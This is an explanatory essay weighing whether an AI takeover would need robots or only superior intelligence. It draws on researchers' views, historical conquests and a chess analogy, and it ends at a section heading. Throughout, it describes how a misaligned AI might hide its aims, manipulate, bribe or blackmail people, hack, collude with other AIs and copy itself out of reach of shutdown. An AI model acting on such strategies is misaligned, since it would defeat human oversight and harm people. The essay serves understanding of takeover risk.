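# Does the Risk of AI Takeover Depend on Intelligence or on Robots?

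## What the dispute is about

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about what it would require. Some think people will have lost control once AI is far more capable than any human, whether or not it has robots, so what matters is how fast AI becomes that capable. Others think that factories, experiments, supply chains and armies limit what intelligence can do, which gives people time to respond. Both groups are discussing AI whose aims conflict with people's, and whether AI will have such aims is a separate question.

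In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which makes the disagreement concrete. Each genius is a copy of one AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The data centre runs millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together. They have the tools of a remote worker, including video, a keyboard and the internet, so they can order materials, direct people, and operate any robot or laboratory instrument that already takes commands from a computer. They have no bodies, and Amodei allows that waiting for the physical world to respond may slow them down.

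The dispute is about whether the country of geniuses in this data centre could take over a world with few useful robots, which is roughly the world of 2026, or would have to wait for machines while people noticed and acted. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra put the output of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands of units and said they were not very useful yet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People still staff the mines, chip factories, power stations and armies.

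Amodei thinks the AI would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over. He treats its lack of a physical body as the best counterargument and answers it in a few lines, saying that the AI could commandeer existing machines and pay or manipulate people. Others who worry about takeover are less sure. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that "a big source of disagreement" is how useful cognitive work is for takeover.

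### Levels of capability and two kinds of explosion

Writers on this subject use artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several senses. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Greenblatt, speaking to 80,000 Hours, reserved "human-level" for AI that can automate a substantial fraction of cognitive jobs. These standards differ in difficulty, but none includes physical work, so AI could meet them all in a world without useful robots. Human-level AI, in the sense that matters for takeover, is about as good as skilled people at most work they do on a computer.

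Wildly superhuman AI, also called "superintelligence", is far better than the best human experts at nearly all thinking tasks, including strategy, science and persuasion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, as AI "much better than humans at almost everything". He said people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. A definition that included this loss of control would settle the dispute by choice of words, so the one above covers only thinking tasks.

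The country of geniuses is harder to place on this scale because Amodei describes it in two ways. His definition requires only that the AI be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Later he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any laureate, statesman or technologist, which comes close to wildly superhuman AI. On the more modest description, it is debatable whether millions of fast geniuses could together strategize at a wildly superhuman level. Someone could therefore believe that wildly superhuman AI would win without robots and still doubt that this country would.

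An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the version most relevant here in a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In this version, the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but each generation of AI uses both much more efficiently than the one before. This loop could run inside existing data centres without any new factories.

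An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production caused by AI and robots building more robots and factories. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, automation has not caused one already because machines took over many manufacturing tasks but still needed people to work alongside them, so anyone who kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, that limit would disappear, and industry could double many times by building more of itself. Growth would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots, although AI could design them and manage the builders.

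An intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion would reinforce each other. AI research would improve robots, and an expanding industry would supply AI with more chips and power. But the two could start at different times. An intelligence explosion could begin with existing hardware, while an industrial explosion needs metal, building sites and, at first, large numbers of human workers.

### Seizing control, keeping it and surviving without people

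The claim that AI "needs robots" is ambiguous. An AI might need physical capacity to seize control, to keep it afterwards, or to survive without people, and these purposes could require very different amounts of physical capacity.

Seizing control means gaining the power to overrule any government, company or army that opposes the AI. Keeping control means holding that power while people try to take it back, for example by cutting the power to the data centres, retaking weapons or training a rival AI. If an AI paralysed a government for a week and people then cut off the AI's electricity, it would have seized some control, but this would not count as a takeover because people reversed it.

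Surviving without people is a separate requirement. Power lines fail and chips wear out, and replacing the chips means mining quartz, making silicon wafers and running some of the most complicated factories in the world. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) calls AI systems self-sufficient if they and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

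A ruler can hold power over workers he depends on. A king who cannot plough, mine or forge would starve if all his subjects stopped work at once. Kings have still ruled for centuries, because they could punish any individual who refused to work and subjects seldom managed to act together.

In a conversation with Lee, Cotra imagines an AI population sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical labour, with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee thinks it would take more like tens of millions of people. He accepts, though, that a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people follow its instructions exactly is possible in theory. He would expect it to become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. He also says he hopes the people would not put up with it.

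Lee's hope reflects a real difference between a king and an AI. A king has soldiers and officials who share in his rule and punish people for him. An AI without robots would have to pay, threaten or persuade people to do that, and the two camps disagree about whether it could succeed against determined opposition. The example of kings cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that needing people is different from having to obey them.

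Cotra also distinguishes takeover from extinction. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that an AI would still need an industrial base even if it killed only most people, though he thought loyal or enslaved humans could provide one as well as robots could. Dependence on human labour therefore gives the AI a strong reason to keep many people alive, but it doesn't ensure that those people would be in charge.

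Conversely, robots could run every mine, chip factory and power station while people still commanded the armies and could shut the robots down. AI would then pass Cotra's test, which concerns only what would happen if everyone died, but people would still be in control.

Survival without people is the easiest of the three to define. Cotra prefers to forecast it partly because what counts as "takeover" is confusing. A government that follows AI advice on every subject has not lost control as long as it could still stop, but in practice nobody may be able to tell whether it could until it tries.

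### The speed claim and the sufficiency claim

The case for disregarding robots rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The speed claim is that AI will become wildly superhuman before robots are plentiful, and the sufficiency claim is that such AI would win without them. The speed claim is a prediction about two growth rates, so data on AI progress and robot production are direct evidence for or against it. Production figures can't settle the sufficiency claim, which is about the outcome of a contest that has never taken place.

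People who think the risk depends mainly on intelligence accept both claims. They think wildly superhuman AI would use people and existing machines for physical work, so the pace of the intelligence explosion determines how long people have to respond. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance against it.

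Those who put physical limits first deny the sufficiency claim, and some also doubt the speed claim. They stress physical bottlenecks, which are steps like running an experiment or building a mine or factory that more thinking speeds up only a little. These steps would delay even plans far beyond human ability, and people could use that time to respond.

Rendall and colleagues report a narrower version of this view from sceptics of rapid economic change, who argue that even a superb idea affects the economy only after firms have bought the necessary inputs, manufactured the product and worked it into everyday use. This argument about growth applies to takeover only if seizing control would require making new things in quantity, which the other side disputes.

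Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that AI becomes wildly superhuman in 2028, when the world has perhaps a hundred thousand clumsy humanoids. The AI designs superb drones and factories, but building them takes years, and in the meantime people can find and disconnect the data centres. The speed claim is then true even though the sufficiency claim is false. The danger grows with the number of robots, and people can act in the time between the arrival of very capable AI and the point when robots are plentiful.

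Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, expects very fast AI progress but still gives physical capacity a large role. According to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, physical embodiment and infrastructure become the main bottleneck to real-world influence once AGI exists in data centres. He expects a rapid economic transformation to remove that bottleneck.

Suppose instead that AI research slows for a long time, and wildly superhuman AI arrives in 2060, in a world with a billion robots. The AI could have taken over without the robots, so the sufficiency claim is true, but the speed claim is false. This world is not obviously safer. The robots would give AI a means of physical force that it would otherwise have needed people to provide, and less capable AI might have been able to use them before 2060.

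The speed claim depends partly on how fast AI improves, and current forecasts of that differ widely. In the discussion with Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. In a separate interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The claim also depends on how many useful robots there will be by then, which these forecasts don't cover. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI-controlled robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027. The speed claim is less likely to be true if AI progress is slower than Kokotajlo thinks, or if robots improve and multiply sooner than most people expect.

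## The argument that superior intelligence is enough

"Game over once AI is wildly superhuman" is an informal name for a family of arguments for the sufficiency claim, and the wording belongs to no particular author. The arguments differ in detail, but most have roughly this structure:

1. An AI is wildly superhuman.
2. Its aims conflict with people's aims, and it will take control if it can.
3. It can exchange messages with people and computers outside its data centre.
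4. Through those messages, it can get people and existing machines to do whatever physical work it needs.
5. With that help, it can defeat everyone who opposes it and stop them from recovering.

Conclusion: the AI will take over, even if it starts without a single robot.

Premises 1 and 2 only specify which AI is under discussion. Premise 3 is hard to deny for any AI that people use, because an AI that sends nothing out is useless to its owners. A company could keep its best model to itself for a while, but Christiano told Patel that if developers held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. Most of the disagreement about robots therefore concerns premises 4 and 5.

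Several people have come close to stating the whole argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years of the time of writing. The group expects this to end with models so capable that calculating what AI can't do becomes "moot". Kokotajlo, a member of the group, told Patel that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who sees no outcome except permanent human disempowerment once superintelligence exists. The employee hopes the AI in charge will be benevolent, so his version of the argument omits premise 2.

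Someone can accept premise 1 without accepting the conclusion. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode of August 2026, Patel said that if six years' worth of AI progress happened in one year after AGI, the result would be "definitively and wildly superhuman". By the end of the episode he was more inclined to believe in a large acceleration, but he still did not think takeover was very likely. Greenblatt put the chance of takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%. His figure also depends on when such AI arrives and what goals it has, so it doesn't measure his confidence that such an AI would win.

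### Acting through other people and their machines

Presidents and generals mostly talk and sign orders, while other people drive the trucks and fire the guns. Premise 4 extends this to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superintelligence. They argue that an AI that can reach users or the internet isn't trapped on its owner's servers. It could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. Like Amodei's country of geniuses, it would have the tools of a remote worker, and it could use them to hack.

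Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. These cases show that someone who can only send messages can still direct serious crime. But a jailed boss usually has lieutenants who knew him before his arrest and a reputation for punishing disloyalty. He also remains in prison, so although he can have a witness threatened, he hasn't defeated the state that locked him up.

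An AI would have to build its organisation from nothing, but it would have some advantages over the boss. It could run many copies of itself, earn money openly, and hire people through companies without telling them who was in charge. It could also divide a project into orders that each look ordinary. The people doing the work wouldn't need to be loyal, because none of them would know what the whole project was for.

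Existing AI systems have already influenced people's behaviour in small ways. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the model had habitually flattered users with no plan to recruit them, and ask what an AI could do if it tried to recruit people. They also mention AI systems that organised a storytelling event, and one that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Complaining to a company or wasting an evening is far less risky than helping to overthrow a government, and nobody has measured how well persuasion works as requests become more dangerous.

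Another argument for the same conclusion relies on the number of AIs rather than their brilliance. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* asks the reader to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as the world's population, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about them and, by the same reasoning, about a similar number of AIs without bodies. The imagined humans are not superhuman, so if the comparison works, human-level AI in large enough numbers might be sufficient. But people on Earth could not send police to the other planet or cut off its electricity, whereas data centres are on Earth and currently need human workers to keep them running. An AI would therefore have to hide its attack until it had copies in places its opponents could not reach, or until those opponents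 no longer dared to switch it off.

An AI might also get robots without stealing them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that companies may willingly put AI in charge of robot fleets. They also think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, so a sufficiently smart AI could do more with the same machines. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Cotra leaned toward the same view, but noted that roboticists disagree about whether robot hands have enough dexterity and sense of touch.

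Competition gives companies and governments a reason to make this handover. Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez how car factories could switch to making robots, as they switched to military goods in wartime, while a superintelligence in a data centre controlled the robots' movements. At first, unskilled workers might do construction jobs with the AI coaching them over their phones. Whoever did this first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. In the takeover story that Greenblatt told on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AIs are already deployed worldwide and using a "robot army" when they turn on people.

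This possibility supports the sufficiency claim less than it may seem to. If companies and armies supply the robots, AI doesn't need to build its own, but how soon it could win still depends partly on how fast people make them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge this when they remark that the longer AI takes to get smart, the more robots will be available to it. Their remark is a good reason to doubt that slow AI progress would be safe, but it isn't a reason to think that an AI could win in 2027 with a few thousand clumsy humanoids.

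How much help an AI needs depends on its plan. Hiring a few people through the internet is plainly possible, while secretly raising an army is close to impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. A plan that small would be easy to staff and hard to notice. But it would rely heavily on the AI being right about things it had little chance to test, and the need for experiments may limit even a very good scientist. A larger plan could use familiar methods, such as buying factories or winning over soldiers, but it would need far more accomplices and run a greater risk of discovery. The case for premise 4 is strongest when the plan is small, but the argument then depends mostly on premise 5.

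### What would make the lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave premise 5 its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to defeat all opposition combined. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could produce such a lead: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

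Bostrom thought that an AI very good at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire five others, each of which would help it turn intelligence into power over the world. It could recruit human helpers through manipulation, gain computers and steal money by hacking, and earn money legally through productive work. Its technology research could lead to weapons that nobody else has, and it could use strategic planning to decide how to use all of this against opponents who are planning too.

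None of the six requires a body, which is why the list appeals to people who disregard robots. But a decisive strategic advantage depends on what both sides have, and the list covers only what the AI can do. A brilliant general without troops may lose to a mediocre one with an army. To win, the AI would have to turn its abilities into hard power (the ability to compel by force) or make its opponents' hard power useless to them, perhaps by deceiving their commanders or disabling their communications. And technology research yields only designs until somebody builds the machines.

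*The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post that goes through much the same list, asks of a system with all these abilities, "what exactly is going to stop you?" People could cut its power, freeze its bank accounts, refuse to make its designs or bomb its data centres. Bostrom anticipated such answers by imagining an AI that hides its intentions and acts openly only once it is too late to stop it. The dispute is then about secrecy, and whether an AI could get far enough ahead before people noticed and agreed on what to do.

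#### How far ahead the AI would be

Those who find premise 5 obvious usually have in mind a very large gap in intelligence between AI and people. Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, illustrated such a gap with chimpanzees. Human brains support complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning, which a chimp wouldn't gain from a faster brain. Even with a brain sped up thousands of times and a decade to work, a chimp couldn't use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model that a person could finish in a few hours. The blog adds that the chimp can't grasp that such abilities exist. If wildly superhuman AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond chimps, people will fail to understand its plans, let alone defeat them.

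The chimp example shows that a difference in the quality of thought can matter more than any difference in speed, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the cleverer side wins. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a city, and for most of that time they could not have ruled the planet. Their power over other animals came from brains together with tools, numbers and knowledge that built up over many generations. An AI would start with most of the knowledge that people have written down, which would save it a great deal of time, but the only tools it would start with are those it could borrow.

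On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described the capability that Greenblatt was forecasting as AI that could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson, the future US president and a famously skilled political operator. That would take superhuman strategy and persuasion. But Johnson gained power through offices that already existed and that other people respected, so an AI that outmanoeuvred him would still need someone to hold the office for it.

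Patel also compared people facing superintelligence to Hezbollah members facing Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A Hezbollah member can't check whether his car or phone is safe, and in September 2024 thousands of booby-trapped pagers exploded in members' hands. They had not foreseen the attack, which is the kind of surprise premise 5 predicts. But Israel's agents needed explosives, workshops and time to prepare a physical product and get it into Hezbollah's supply chain, and Hezbollah was badly weakened but survived. The comparison makes an unforeseen attack by AI more believable, but it doesn't show whether one such attack would be enough.

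#### Who the opposition would be

Premise 5 also depends on who the AI would have to defeat. If AI systems about as good as skilled people exist for several years before any AI far exceeds human ability, defenders can use them to find security holes, watch for suspicious orders and monitor other AIs. The contest would then be between the best AI and many slightly weaker ones, and the gap in ability might be much smaller than the one between people and chimps.

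The weaker AIs might not defend people, though. Greenblatt thinks AIs could form a conspiracy too complicated for people to follow, even if one of the AIs reported it. He gave several reasons to expect AIs from different companies to be similar, including shared lineages and, in future, shared memory that people can't read. Traits can also pass from one model to the next through training data. He said, for example, that Google DeepMind found one of its models gloomy and traced this to data used early in its training, which had the same effect even after the company filtered out every gloomy example.

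Patel was not persuaded that billions of AI copies from rival companies would join an uprising just because some of them had learned to work in teams. There is no good evidence yet about what they would do. A pause of several years at human-level AI would help defenders only if the AIs they relied on stayed on their side.

### Three conquests and their limits as precedents

A few historical conquests seem to fit premises 4 and 5 quite well. Kokotajlo (2020) collected three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was arguing against the view that taking over the world first requires more power than the rest of the world combined.

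Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 he had brought down the Aztec Empire, which had several million inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire with 168 men in 1532 and captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon at the town of Cajamarca, although an Inca army of tens of thousands was nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control the region's trade for Portugal, a small kingdom with no obvious economic or technological advantage over the great powers of Asia. He governed some of the ports, including Goa and Malacca, but did not try to conquer the large inland states.

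Kokotajlo thinks modest advantages in technology and strategy explain most of these victories. He warned readers that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and did not regard them as proof of anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and knew much more about the subject, but his overall opinion had not changed.

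The conquerors' forces look less astonishingly small once local allies are counted. Kokotajlo himself put native allies at 98% of Cortés's army during the war against the Aztecs. Cities such as Tlaxcala, which had fought the Aztecs for generations, supplied tens of thousands of warriors for their own purposes. Pizarro also found local support, and he arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Local forces fought beside Afonso in many of his battles. The Spaniards conquered Mexico by joining one side of a war and ending up in charge of it.

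This counts against the idea that a few clever outsiders can beat everyone, but it supports premise 4. An AI might never have to fight all of humanity, because humanity seldom unites. It could offer one country or faction an advantage over its rivals and let that faction's soldiers do the fighting. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to foresee what Spanish rule would mean for Mexico. People today have at least been warned about AI, although a government losing a war may ignore the warnings.

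Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and much of the population. An epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, had probably killed the Inca ruler whose death set off the civil war. Kokotajlo fairly replies that Afonso had no such help in Asia. But Afonso had ships armed with heavy guns, and the Spaniards had steel armour, swords and horses. All three commanders arrived with the kind of physical advantage that an AI without robots would lack.

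The historical record is also one-sided. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquistadors' letters and memoirs present a violent and exploitative enterprise as a just war and treat the native population as childlike. Writers trying to justify the conquest had reason to exaggerate their own cunning and play down their allies' contributions.

Anyone who looks only at successful conquests will overrate small forces. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, and he recovered only because Tlaxcala took him in. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 but failed to capture it. The cleverer or better-equipped side doesn't reliably win larger wars either. Hannibal, perhaps the ablest general of antiquity, destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but he lost the war because Rome could keep raising new legions. The United States had far better weapons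 than North Vietnam but withdrew in 1973 without achieving its aims.

Neither these defeats nor the conquests settle whether premise 5 is true, because every contestant was human. There is no reason to think Cortés was more intelligent than the Aztec emperor Moctezuma, but he had different equipment and knew more about conquest. A supporter of the sufficiency claim can argue that if such small differences were enough to topple empires, a vast difference in intelligence would surely be enough too. That inference fails if equipment decided the outcome, and we can't tell from the historical cases whether equipment or knowledge was decisive.

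### Routes that nobody can specify

Moctezuma received Cortés as a guest in a capital full of his own warriors, and within days Cortés had taken him hostage there. Supporters of the sufficiency claim think people today are in Moctezuma's position, because they can prepare only for the attacks they think of, and a far better strategist would choose a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares say the belief that AI is stuck in a box rests on a "failure of imagination", since people who hold it don't even credit the AI with the resourcefulness they would show in its place.

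The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a superior intelligence would find some way to take over. If a sceptic explains why a cyberattack, a pathogen or bribing a general would fail, a supporter can always answer that the AI would think of something else. No objection to a particular plan ever counts against the conclusion, so the conclusion is of very little use for predicting what will happen.

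Patel raised a similar complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast about the claim that AI could become more dangerous even as its scores on safety tests improve, asking "how do we falsify this?" Greenblatt replied that better scores are good news and that worse ones would worry him more. In 2025 he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. He said events had roughly matched this, apart from a recent increase in bad behaviour he had not predicted. His claim about behaviour can therefore be tested against evidence and sometimes fail, whereas the claim that superior intelligence is enough has never been tested in a comparable way.

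#### What a chess master's victory shows

Yudkowsky has long used an example from chess to answer the complaint that no one can say exactly how an AI would take over. Someone who plays against a world champion can't predict the champion's moves, because if he could, he would be just as good a player himself. He can still predict confidently that the champion will win. Yudkowsky's point is that we can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about, so it is a mistake to demand the exact steps before believing in the danger.

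The reply is correct about chess, and the chess rating system shows why. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Anyone can make these forecasts without knowing what moves the players will make. But the forecasts deserve confidence because the ratings come from thousands of finished games. There are no finished games between a superintelligence and a civilisation from which to work out a rating. A forecast for that contest has to rely on a general belief that intelligence wins, which is the claim in dispute.

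Chess is also unusually fair. Both players begin with the same pieces, see the whole board and follow rules that neither can change, so skill decides the result. Even a perfect player can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate, though the same player would beat most opponents if he also had a queen and two rooks. A forecast for an AI without robots therefore has to estimate what resources the AI starts with, which can't be inferred from its intelligence.

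Real conflict also differs from chess in ways that favour the AI. A chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces, but an AI might bribe people on the other side or persuade them that they are on the same side. It could therefore begin with very little and take most of what it needed from its opponents. This is the best reason to think that a lack of robots would not prevent a takeover. But the chess argument then depends again on premise 4, and on how many people an AI could bribe, deceive or frighten before the rest reacted.

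Skill may also have limits. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that skill at chess reaches a plateau, because play is already close to the best possible and extra intelligence can improve it only slightly. Persuasion might also reach a plateau, since even a perfect argument can't persuade someone who refuses to listen. The world offers many more options than a chessboard, so the limits on strategy are probably further off. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI said that an AI that masters chess and one that works out world conquest differ in the complexity of the problem. Greater complexity gives a planner more options, but also more ways to be wrong about what will happen next.

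#### Many routes with shared obstacles

Supporters could argue that takeover may be likely even if sceptics are right that each individual plan is unlikely to work. Suppose an AI has ten possible routes to power, each with a 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent and the AI can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Routes that nobody has thought of would raise that chance further.

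This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If all ten routes require the AI to work unnoticed for a year, and it has a 30% chance of doing so, its total chance of success can't exceed 30%, however many routes there are. A failed first attempt would also alert people and might get the AI shut down before it could try another. But a patient AI could choose its moment and attempt only the most promising route. These figures are invented and aren't estimates of the real odds, but they show that physical bottlenecks matter most when many different plans share the same one.

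#### What theory and analogy can establish

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, objects to predictions that simply continue a historical trend. It argues that to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, one should reason from what such a bomb does, including the energy it releases and the economic effects of losing a region 300 miles wide. This standard is sensible, but it is hard to meet for anyone who relies on unspecified routes to power. We can estimate the bomb's effects because we know how it causes them, whereas someone who predicts takeover by an unknown plan can't describe how superior intelligence would lead to it.

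Theory is more useful for the individual steps of the argument than for the argument as a whole. It can show that an AI without a body isn't necessarily harmless, since it can send money and instructions over the internet to people who can do physical work. It also gives good reason to expect that a more intelligent AI will find more routes to takeover. The conquistadors show that an outsider can sometimes turn a divided society's own soldiers against it. But neither theory nor analogy can establish quantities such as how much physical work the easiest takeover plan would need, how long it would take, and how likely people are to notice in time. Anyone who says that a wildly superhuman AI would certainly win, or certainly lose, is guessing at those quantities.

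On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called many of the current arguments for misalignment and takeover "illegible conceptual arguments" that are hard to judge, and said he might be getting much of this wrong. He expects experience with more capable AI to settle some of the disagreements, and hopes this happens before it is too late.

How much of that experience people get depends on the speed of progress, even if every premise is true. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow path in which AI reaches the level of an average person and then takes another fifty years to overtake the cleverest people. During those decades people could work with AIs as equals, test them repeatedly and build institutions for cooperation. An AI that satisfied premise 1 would then face opponents with fifty years of practice. If the same progress took one year, the AI would face roughly the governments, armies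 and computer networks that exist now.

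## The argument that thinking runs into physical limits

The sufficiency claim could be false even if AI becomes as capable as its supporters expect. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) listed reasons to expect gradual economic change and added that none of them came from pessimism about AI models. He expects the models to be very good and thinks much of their extra intelligence will go to waste.

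In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He also doubted that superhuman AI would ever exist, partly because human intelligence might already be close to the maximum. That doubt is less convincing now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals at Go to never losing to the strongest. But Kelly's criticism of thinkism doesn't depend on a limit to intelligence, because an AI far cleverer than any person could still have to wait for a cell to divide.

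Critics who make this argument point out that some knowledge comes only from slow experiments, some processes are too chaotic to forecast, nobody has written down certain skills, and institutions act slowly. Intelligence can get around some of these obstacles better than others, and an obstacle that slows the economy may do little to slow a takeover.

### Knowledge that needs experiments

Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every paper ever published, because the papers don't contain the answer, and cells age at their own pace. He also thinks that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

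This goes too far, because old data sometimes contain discoveries that people have missed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, without needing a new instrument. A wildly superhuman AI would probably find a good deal more in existing data. But other physicists still had to photograph an eclipse in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction about starlight.

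How much time intelligence saves depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and researchers spend four of them thinking and six waiting for cells, animals and patients. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the four years to a day and a half, but the drug still takes six years. A better scientist would also choose better experiments, which could save much more. If the six years consist of twelve consecutive six-month experiments, and the AI can pick out the three that matter, the drug takes eighteen months.

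Simulation might replace some experiments. Kelly accepts that it helps researchers find the most promising ideas, and that AI will speed up discovery significantly. But he argues that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out, and that researchers have to check in real time whether the omission matters.

The physics of materials shows how much computer memory accuracy can require. In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines almost everything about a crystal. But a computer needs about *K*^(3*N*) numbers to store the exact quantum state of *N* electrons, with *K* points along each dimension of space. For the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, ten points per dimension give 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

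Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for one popular method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate method as the fourth power. If a supercomputer needs one minute to simulate 100 electrons with the faster method and 100 minutes with the more accurate one, then 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the first and 19,000 years with the second. Even the more accurate method has been off by about 8% in predicting the band gap of diamond, a basic electrical property of a very simple crystal.

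An AI might find much better approximations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, gets good results without solving the exact equations. But it learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists worked out in laboratories over half a century, and people who design new proteins with AI still have to test them. Mathematics limits how accurate a quick calculation can be, but for most practical problems nobody knows where that limit is.

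### Processes too chaotic to forecast

Experiments may eventually show how a cell ages, but they will never tell anyone what the weather will be on a particular afternoon next year. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points that no instrument can tell apart lead to quite different outcomes. If the error in a forecast starts at *e*, doubles every *T* days and makes the forecast useless once it reaches *E*, the forecast lasts

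*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where tiny disturbances grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't remove the errors in them.

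Politics and war may not be chaotic in this strict sense, but they depend on many details that nobody recorded. An AI can't deduce the name of a stranger's childhood cat if the name appears nowhere in its data. For the same reason, it couldn't predict that a guard would happen to come to work early on the day of a coup. If a plan needs fifty people to behave as predicted, and each independently has a 98% chance of doing so, the plan works only about 36% of the time.

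So an AI couldn't safely compute every move of a takeover in advance. It could still adjust its plan as events unfolded, as human conspirators do, and if it thought many times faster than people, it could revise the plan several times before its opponents finished a meeting. Unpredictability also affects the people trying to stop the AI. It hurts the AI most if the plan has to work the first time.

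### Skills that come from practice

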